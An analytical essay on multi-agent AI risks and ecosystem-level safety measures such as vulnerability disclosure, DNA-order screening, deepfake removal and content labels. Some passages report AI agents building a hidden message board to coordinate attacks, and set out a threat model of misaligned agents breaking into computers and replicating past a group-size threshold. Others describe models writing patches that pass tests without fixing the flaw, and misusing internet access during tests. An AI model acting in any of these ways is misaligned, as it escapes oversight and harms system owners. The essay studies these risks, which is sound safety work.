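A group of agents can have a bias that its members don't show when tested alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes an experiment in which 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. Each turn, two randomly paired agents each choose a letter. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five turns and doesn't know it belongs to a larger group.

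With all four models tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. When the only choices were Q and M, one letter won more often than the other, even though neither was better and agents without any memory chose each about half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1, agents without memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. By their third turn, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, and later matches reinforced its lead.

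The bias came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. A test of new agents can't detect this asymmetry because they have no history to respond to. Developers could find it by giving a single agent invented histories, but they would need to know which ones to try.

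The researchers also added agents that always played the losing letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up from 2% to 67% of the group before the others switched. At the low end, an attacker could change the behaviour of a large group by controlling very few of its members.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might just be repeating published research on such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models believed they had a single partner, and that they couldn't work out which letter should win from knowing the game. The objection is a good reason to doubt that AI agents invent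 conventions the way people do. It matters less for safety, because a bias in a group of agents affects the people who rely on them, whatever its source. A larger limitation is that choosing between two letters is very different from choosing between two job applicants.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two self-driving cars each wait for the other to move. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach a deal that would suit them all. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

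They also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may know different things or be unable to make promises that others trust. Small errors can spread through a network, and agents that react to each other can create feedback loops. Competition may reward bad traits, and attackers can exploit the connections between agents. A group may also acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has.

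When Hammond and colleagues drew up this list in February 2025, most of the risks on it had not yet occurred. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided a real example. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents created a message board inside the company's systems and used it to share security weaknesses and coordinate their attacks. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) suggests that agents that were already misbehaving persuaded others to join them. A developer that had tested each agent alone could have missed both behaviors.

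### Can a group of agents grow out of control?

Crawley and Tanaka consider a worse possibility. Misaligned agents might break into computers and use them to start more agents, which could then break into more computers. Defenders would shut some agents down, and others would lose access to the computers they had broken into. Crawley and Tanaka use a model from ecology to work out when such a population would grow.

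Suppose first that every agent works alone. In each period of length τ, an agent's attempt to start new agents succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. The population also loses a fraction μ of its members in each period. If there are N agents, the population changes at the rate given by

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if κq is greater than μ and shrinks if κq is smaller. Having more agents increases gains and losses in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. Testing one agent would be enough to find q.

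If the agents instead cooperate on a joint attempt, its chance of success, p(N), can rise with the size of the group:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population now grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. A small group may fall below this threshold and die out, while a larger group of identical agents exceeds it and grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the biologist Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

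Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which the agents can divide among themselves. They assume that each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)⁻ᵝ

Here p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. In the paper's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate μ/κ is 20%, and β is 0.035. The table shows the result if a successful attempt adds one agent for every two in the group (κ = 0.5) and the group loses a tenth of its members each period (μ = 0.1).

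| Agents in the group | Chance of success | Expected change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see the population shrink and might conclude that the model was safe. Above about 463 agents, the population would grow, even though no agent had become more capable.

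Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and it doesn't establish that any existing group of agents is near such a threshold. The threshold is also very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. Doubling β would lower the threshold from 463 agents to about 86, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400.

The threshold also depends on some assumptions that favor the agents. One is that a single success lets every member of the group start new agents. If each success added only a fixed number, losses would overtake gains once the group was large enough. Another is that defenders remove the same fraction of a large group as of a small one, although 10,000 agents breaking into computers would probably attract more attention than 16. A third is that the agents don't run out of computers to break into.

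Even so, it identifies a gap in testing. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. They recommend gradually increasing group size in controlled environments and measuring how success changes. Developers could do this without accepting the rest of the theory.

### Loyal agents with rival owners

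Aligning a model usually means making it do what its user or owner wants. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in 2020 that this doesn't remove the risks that arise when several parties have different interests, and Hammond and colleagues cite them on this point.

For example, suppose two companies fish the same lake, and each asks its own perfectly aligned agent for advice. If both companies hold back, each earns £3 million a year. If both overfish, each earns £2 million. If only one overfishes, it earns £4 million and the other earns £1 million. Whatever its rival does, a company earns £1 million more by overfishing. If each agent considers only its own company's profit and the two can't make a binding agreement, both will recommend overfishing, and each company will earn £2 million instead of £3 million. Making the agents more loyal to their companies wouldn't help.

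Hammond and colleagues therefore want more research on agents that can cooperate on behalf of the people they serve. They think relatively few real situations are zero-sum, so a deal that benefits everyone often exists. The two fishing companies could also agree to a quota that a regulator enforces. This ecosystem intervention would work whether people or AI agents ran the boats.

### Losing influence gradually

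Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to keep them going. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even autocrats some reason to educate people and keep their support.

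If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions will lose business to companies that don't. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could change in a similar way. Destructive ideas used to be limited because the communities they badly damaged tended to fail, and the ideas died out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without needing healthy human communities.

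Kulveit and colleagues write that people might become richer than they are today but have little say in what the economy produces or how governments act. In a more severe outcome they describe, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs.

The paper's figures support its description of the present better than its forecast. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. These figures show how much the economy still depends on people, but not that this has begun to change. A long fall in workers' share of income would be some evidence for the theory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

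Chassang's work tests on a small scale whether competition could push out concern for humans. In a simulated economy, AI farmers grow barley or hops, trade with each other to make beer, and decide how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Each farmer follows a short written constitution, which it revises after every round. Farmers that give humans less beer can expand faster.

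When all the farmers started out generous, selfish versions soon took over. Generosity lasted longer when the constitution barred farmers from trading with selfish partners, but it still eventually collapsed. It lasted longest among farmers that shared and refused trade, but did both only when enough others did too, because this kept them from ruining themselves when outnumbered. Chassang designed the game so that generosity slows expansion, and left out any government that could tax the farmers or break up the largest farms. The simulation shows how the pressure could work, but not how strong it would be in a real economy.

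### Wouldn't aligned systems warn us?

Truly aligned AI systems would presumably notice if people were losing influence and tell them. A good assistant could explain which policies would protect its user and help millions of people agree on a response. Hammond and colleagues give this hope some support, since they think AI agents could make it easier to represent many people's interests and let them make decisions together.

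Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection, that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They reply that people would lose their various means of resistance at the same time. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. A warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete, because a company that heeds it alone may lose business to those that ignore it, just as a fishing company loses money if it alone limits its catch.

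Much depends on whom the systems are aligned with. A company's agent might help to draft a new law, while a citizen's equally well-aligned assistant warns that it would weaken workers. Hammond and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense of alignment, in which a system does what its user wants, from a broad sense, in which its actions are good. The objection is much stronger for alignment in the broad sense, but they say the narrow sense has become more common.

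While most people still earn wages and can vote governments out, a warning could lead to laws that bind every company at once, so that no company loses business by complying. The same warning would achieve much less once governments no longer depended on their citizens for money and work.

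## What have changes to the deployment ecosystem achieved, and where have they backfired?

Changes to the ecosystem can act at several points between the creation of a model and the damage someone does with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides that path into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Training, filters and limits on release act on the first two steps. Measures that act later, which the paper calls "adaptation", reduce the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

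The paper distinguishes three kinds of adaptation and illustrates them with spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages aimed at particular targets. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, as when a company hides its employees' contact details or a government threatens punishment. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise the messages or letting very few employees open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. A company might keep false documents on its servers so that a thief can't tell which stolen plans are real.

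Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation because they expect models to become harder to control. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 in 2020 using an estimated $4.6 million of computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, more people can train a capable model, and a regulator trying to supervise them all might eventually have to supervise private citizens. The paper compares adaptation to part of climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also spend money on coping with the warming that happens anyway.

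The framework is meant to help people think of measures, and the paper doesn't claim that its examples work. Its categories overlap with work on models, since one of its defences against losing control to AI is alignment research. It also recommends releasing models in stages, a limit on release that gives society time to adapt. Software security has provided a large test of that idea.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

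All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker break in. To fix one, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then write a correction, called a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch. AI models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

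In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave early access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that other companies would soon have equally capable models and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. If defenders searched their own code first, attackers would find fewer flaws in it.

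Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Some partners also quickly fixed the flaws they found. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. The table shows the figures for 2 November 2026.

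| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Only the other 1,862 came from the reviewed group, so thousands of confirmed flaws had not been reported. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, and users are not protected until they install the patches.

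VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even harsher assessment, counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

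The larger figure gives a fairer picture of recent progress. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 421 in early September, so maintainers released about 208 more patches over the next two months. But the models found 11,813 more candidates in that time, or about 57 for every new patch. Patching was therefore far behind discovery, even on the count that favours Anthropic.

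VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial interest in how people see the project. The public figures also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them before users have installed the patches. That is a good reason to delay publication, but the delay makes it hard for outsiders to judge the project's success.

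### The burden on maintainers

Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Business customers using another Claude model were faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own code. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the customers' total includes flaws of every severity, but a company with paid engineers and control of its own code has an advantage.

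Maintainers also spend time checking reports that turn out to be wrong or exaggerated. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The results were particularly poor for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess.

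Anthropic's confirmation rate of 94.2% doesn't contradict that. It covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and it includes real flaws that somebody else had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. It therefore shows that the models usually find real mistakes in the code, but not that most reports are worth a maintainer's time.

The flood of reports has already changed how curl handles them. Cornelißen notes that since late October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so anyone can read about those flaws before a patch exists. Cornelißen also runs a much smaller scanning project, which checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. This suggests that maintainers fix more flaws when someone else has checked the reports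 first, though the sample is small and Cornelißen is describing his own work.

### What a record number of flaws means

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A different count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's project accounts for about 0.5% of the 2026 total, which means many others are also finding flaws with AI.

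Microsoft's patches have increased even faster. Its October update alone fixed more flaws than the company had fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits large language models with finding so many. By 10 November, the company had fixed more than 5,100 flaws that year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). About half of those fixes came in October and November.

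Most of these flaws were already in the software, so the higher count doesn't mean that software has become worse. Recorded cases of a disease rise in the same way when a health service starts screening for it. Universal health checks found more disease without reducing deaths in most trials. Finding more vulnerabilities will likewise do little good unless defenders fix the ones that attackers would have used.

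Attackers exploit very few vulnerabilities. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has remained stable. But the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Google's stricter count also rose, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026).

Some of that increase may be a side effect of disclosure. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. For example, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw a group of attackers using it, and five more groups followed within the week.

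Suppose a company needs 30 days to test and install a patch. If attackers take 40 days to turn the patch into an attack, the company is safe. If AI cuts their time to four days, the company is exposed for 26 days, even though the flaw's finder and the software's maintainers did everything properly. Companies can't safely skip the testing, because a patch may break other software on their network. Krebs reports that Microsoft's enormous updates are straining the teams that do this work. One security researcher advised them to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that the US government had listed as exploited by mid-October.

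Rose presumed that removing a hazard was safe, but thought that adding a protection needed evidence. A patch usually passes his test for the people who install it, because it removes a hazard, but publishing it can increase the danger for everyone else. Defenders still have reason to find and fix flaws, since attackers with similar models can find them too, but finding a flaw early is worth much less if the patch arrives late. Older weaknesses also matter, since the attackers in the NCSC's warning relied on them.

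### Can AI also do the repairs?

If models can find flaws so quickly, they might also be able to fix them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for the password company 1Password in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked two leading models to patch six serious, complicated vulnerabilities, with varying instructions and help. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did.

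Few patches succeeded. The models often blocked one route to a flaw and left others open, or added a check that passed the tests without correcting the underlying mistake. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or create a new one than to fix the original. We can't infer from six difficult flaws how models do on routine ones, and the companies have since released stronger models. But a patch that only appears to work may be worse than no patch, because the maintainer stops looking for a fix.

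Machine-checked proof can reduce that danger. A developer writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, rather than testing it on many inputs, and a simple program checks each step of the proof. This used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system), took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude sometimes had to fix flaws in a library before it could complete the proof.

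*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes proofs about 123 software libraries. Such proofs are an especially good form of ecosystem intervention because they rule out certain flaws, whichever model or person is looking for them. They also relieve maintainers of some of the checking. But they cover only the properties that somebody chose to state. For one library for RISC-V chips, they show that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, as long as the program does one thing at a time. They don't show that the library is free of every flaw. The proof for the seL4 kernel establishes much more about how the whole kernel behaves. The 123 libraries are also a small part of the world's software.

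Money could help with repair too. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that the fund consists of credits. Credits can help maintainers scan code and draft patches, but they don't pay volunteers to review those patches. Anthropic has said it intends to shift its support from finding flaws to reporting, fixing and deploying patches. That is the right direction, since experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the main bottleneck when Anthropic widened access again in October.

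### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it denies an attacker a material they need. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

Many gene synthesis suppliers already screen their orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. That figure probably overstates the protection, because an attacker can seek out a supplier outside the group. Suppliers that screen also have to pay for software and for experts to review false alarms, which gives an advantage to competitors that don't.

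Suppliers that screen orders don't always do so reliably. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised test orders that should have raised an alarm. The orders came in the name of a genuine biosecurity organisation, which may have reassured some suppliers, so a stranger might not have succeeded as often.

AI can also weaken screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that some screening software missed many harmful proteins that the researchers had used AI to redesign so that they looked less like the originals. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins. Several software makers then improved their tools, which afterwards caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins judged most likely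 to still work. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would be dangerous. This is one of the better examples of adaptation, because the software makers could correct the weakness without changing any AI model.

Governments have been slow to make screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. US rules from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for replacing them. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025. A rule tied to research grants covers many legitimate laboratories but not private buyers, whom a determined attacker could most easily pose as.

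Screening adds a protection without removing the underlying hazard, so Rose would have demanded good evidence for it. The available evidence measures how many test sequences the software catches. Attacks are far too rare for anyone to count how many screening has prevented. The case for screening therefore depends partly on how little it burdens honest customers, most of whom notice nothing unless an order raises a false alarm.

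### Sexual deepfakes

Governments have acted against both the people who use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent and the services that spread those images. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, using the threat of prosecution as a form of avoidance. Since May 2026 it has also provided a remedy by requiring platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

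Removal doesn't depend on knowing which model made the image, so it also covers images from open-weight models. But the victim has to find the image and report it first, and other people can copy it many times in 48 hours. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also worry that people could use the process to remove lawful material they dislike. Platforms face penalties for leaving an image up and have little reason to resist a false complaint.

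App stores and service providers can act earlier. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 102 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 of them after the group and journalists contacted the company. Removing those apps took far less effort than pursuing each user would have, although their makers can still operate through websites. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfake videos, closed in May 2025, and its operators blamed the loss of an essential service provider. Withdrawing hosting or payment services can sometimes achieve more than a long series of removal requests.

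The most revealing case began in the last days of 2025, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate does not measure how many showed real people without their consent, but the number was clearly large.

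X and Grok belong to the same company, so it is easy to confuse changes to the platform with changes to the model. On 9 January 2026, X changed the platform by limiting Grok's image tools in public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make images there, but anyone could still use Grok's separate app and website. A few days later, X said it had blocked Grok on the network from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, and would block some kinds of image in countries where they were illegal. Both were safeguards around the model that did not require retraining it.

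Reuters reporters then sent Grok photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, sometimes telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. Rival chatbots refused the same or similar requests. The platform changes therefore reduced what appeared publicly on X more than they changed what Grok would produce in private.

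Regulators had also put pressure on the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. All this happened within a few weeks, amid heavy press coverage, so nobody can say which action made X change its rules. The rivals' refusals show that a developer could have prevented most of the problem in the model itself, with little effect on honest users. Disabling the function also removes the hazard instead of adding a protection against it, and spares victims the work of finding every copy.

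Ecosystem measures are still needed for open-weight models and for apps built on them. They work less well when they replace a safeguard that a large developer could easily install, because they leave most of the burden on victims.

### Labels and age checks

Labels on AI-made material are meant to help people judge it without stopping them from seeing it, but people may then trust anything without a label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found such an effect in *The Implied Truth Effect*, an experiment on warnings attached to false news headlines. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without one.

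Whether such a scheme helps overall therefore depends on how much it covers. On these figures, a warning reduces sharing by 13.7 percentage points for each false headline that gets one and increases it by 6.4 points for each that doesn't. If fact-checkers label a share c of false headlines, the average change in sharing is

−13.7c + 6.4(1 − c)

The net change in sharing is zero when c, the share of false headlines that are labelled, is about 0.32. Labelling half the false headlines would reduce sharing by about 3.7 percentage points, while labelling a tenth would increase it by about 4.4. These estimates assume that both effects stay the same size however many headlines are labelled. That is unlikely, since people who rarely see a warning may not read much into its absence. Labelling true headlines as well removed the effect of a missing warning in the experiment, but it would give fact-checkers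 much more work.

Those warnings marked headlines as false, whereas a label that marks a story as AI-generated doesn't show whether it is true, since both AI and people can write true or false stories. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested AI labels on nearly 5,000 people. The labels made people less inclined to believe and share headlines, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

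The AI label can therefore harm honest publishers who use AI and disclose it, while someone spreading lies with an open-weight model can leave it off. The evidence that missing labels make falsehoods more believable comes mainly from fact-checking warnings, and AI labels may have a weaker effect. But AI labels are also likely to miss more of the material they are meant to mark, because they depend largely on its makers to cooperate. Labels add some protection but could plausibly backfire, so platforms should measure how labels affect belief in unlabelled material before using them everywhere.

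Many US states now require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, and these laws provide better evidence on what happens when an access rule covers only some suppliers. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared searches in states that passed such laws with a weighted combination of other states where searches had previously followed a similar path. In the three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%.

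These percentages have different starting points, so they don't mean that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second. Searches also don't reveal age. The laws may have kept some children away from pornography altogether, while many who moved were probably adults who didn't want to hand over identity documents. A site that ignores the law may also be less careful about illegal material, so people who move to it could end up worse off.

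Under the law, adults give up some privacy, and sites that obey lose visitors to those that don't. A regulator who starts with the largest site will reach the most people quickly, but that site's competitors will have a reason not to comply until the regulator enforces the law against them too.

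## Does effort on one strategy weaken the other?

Most of these measures can be used together. A developer can train a model to refuse fraud while a mail provider improves its filters. But combining them helps less if effort on one strategy weakens the other, and critics have suggested several ways this could happen. A well-behaved model might make people careless about other protections, or make new laws seem unnecessary. Alignment might bring dangerous systems to market sooner. And protections that look separate might all fail for the same reason.

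### Do safe models make people careless?

*The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay published by the Collective Intelligence Project and written by the research organisation's founding engineer, argues that work on making models behave well could be harmful. It claims that when a company demonstrates a chatbot that refuses to write malicious code, developers who build products on it take this as permission to leave out security controls. The essay compares the model to a bank teller who follows every rule and still helps a fraudster, because one teller can't see the whole scheme. Banks therefore also have transaction limits and audits, which work whatever the teller believed. The essay recommends building AI products the same way, with strict limits on the data and networks each agent can reach.

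That advice is sound whether or not developers become careless. The essay includes no data on what developers do. A researcher could test the claim by giving developers the same model and task, telling only half of them that the model had done well in safety tests, and counting the security controls each group built.

We can at least work out how large the effect would have to be. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the surrounding controls catch 90% of these failures, so one gets through. Better training then reduces the 10 failures to two.

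| Share of failures the controls catch | Failures that get through per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 90%, as before | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| None | 2 |

The model is five times safer, but the product is no safer if developers relax their controls until the controls catch only half of the failures. If developers remove them, the product is twice as dangerous as before the training. Either would be a large change in developers' behaviour, so slightly more carelessness would reduce the benefit of alignment without cancelling it.

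Such behaviour is called risk compensation, as when a driver who feels safer in a seat belt drives faster. The closest evidence in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) is that American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy. A study in Argentina found a similar pattern. One explanation is "single-action bias", in which taking one action against a danger reduces the fear that would have prompted more. But farmers who adapt may differ from their neighbours in other ways, and supporting a policy is not the same as taking precautions on one's own farm.

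After models misused internet access during tests in 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both restricted it in their tests. Visible misconduct can therefore prompt stronger controls, but this doesn't show that good conduct leads people to drop them.

### Do individual remedies crowd out systemic ones?

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent about two decades designing ways to help people save more, eat better or use less energy. Many of these were nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. They now think this was a mistake. They distinguish the "i-frame", which treats social problems as failings of individuals, from the "s-frame", which looks at the rules and institutions they live under.

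They argue that nudges achieve little, citing an analysis of 126 trials run by two American government units. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in trials published in academic journals. But they worry more that nudges reduce support for taxes and regulation. Companies that oppose regulation have long encouraged people to see problems as their personal responsibility. Fossil fuel companies, for example, have promoted the individual carbon footprint.

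Loewenstein and two colleagues tested the effect on public support in a series of experiments. In one, they asked 201 people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only whether to introduce the tax. Others could also choose a nudge that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. This second group could choose both, but only 55% supported the tax, compared with 70% of those who were not offered the nudge.

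A nudge about pensions did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. The effect also wasn't limited to people who knew little about policy. Among alumni of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, and 59% did when asked about the green nudge first. The effect was smaller in some of the other experiments, and in one direct repeat, the drop in support from 72% to 63% could have been due to chance.

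Support for the tax was 72% among people who were told how little the nudge would reduce emissions, compared with 60% among those who read about the nudge without that explanation. Support for the nudge hardly changed. People seem to have given up on the tax partly because they overestimated how much the nudge would reduce emissions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges and worked on more than 2,000 US government regulations, rejects the idea that measures aimed at individuals stop systemic ones. In *The real world of policymaking* (2023), he writes that he knows of no case in which this has happened. He thinks the reverse is more plausible, because a label or warning can alert officials to a problem and build support for stronger action. In his view, surveys can't show what happens to real legislation.

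Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, reply that other senior officials have told them of cases where the promise of a nudge did weaken support for reform. Neither side's recollections settle the matter. But Chater and Loewenstein also narrow the original claim, agreeing that the two kinds of measure can support each other and that crowding out is not a leading cause of slow progress on climate change. They see the danger in presenting a modest individual measure as an alternative to a systemic one.

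Later experiments also disagree. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, in *Costly Distractions*, argue that individual and systemic views of a problem compete for people's limited attention. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested for this effect among 303 people in Iran and more than 900 in Australia. Participants rated lists of climate measures that ranged from entirely individual, through an even mix, to entirely systemic. A comparison group took a science quiz instead. Which list participants saw made no significant difference to their support for systemic policies.

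Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been less inclined to see the measures as rivals. Their task was also different. Rating a list of lifestyle changes doesn't invite people to treat one of them as a substitute for a tax, whereas offering a nudge and a tax together may. This fits Chater and Loewenstein's narrower claim, although none of these studies tracked what governments did afterwards.

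Nobody in this debate studied AI. The closest equivalent would be a company that promotes its model's refusals as a reason not to pass a law on DNA screening. The carbon tax result suggests an easy remedy. The company could publish what its refusals can't prevent, including misuse of other companies' models.

### Why attention drifts towards individuals

Work on individuals may attract more effort even if nobody's opinions change, because its results are easier to see. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) describes an "individualising pull" in public health. Money and political attention go to programmes whose beneficiaries can be identified. Governments that promise to tackle the social causes of illness often end up funding advice on how to live, a pattern that researchers call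 "lifestyle drift".

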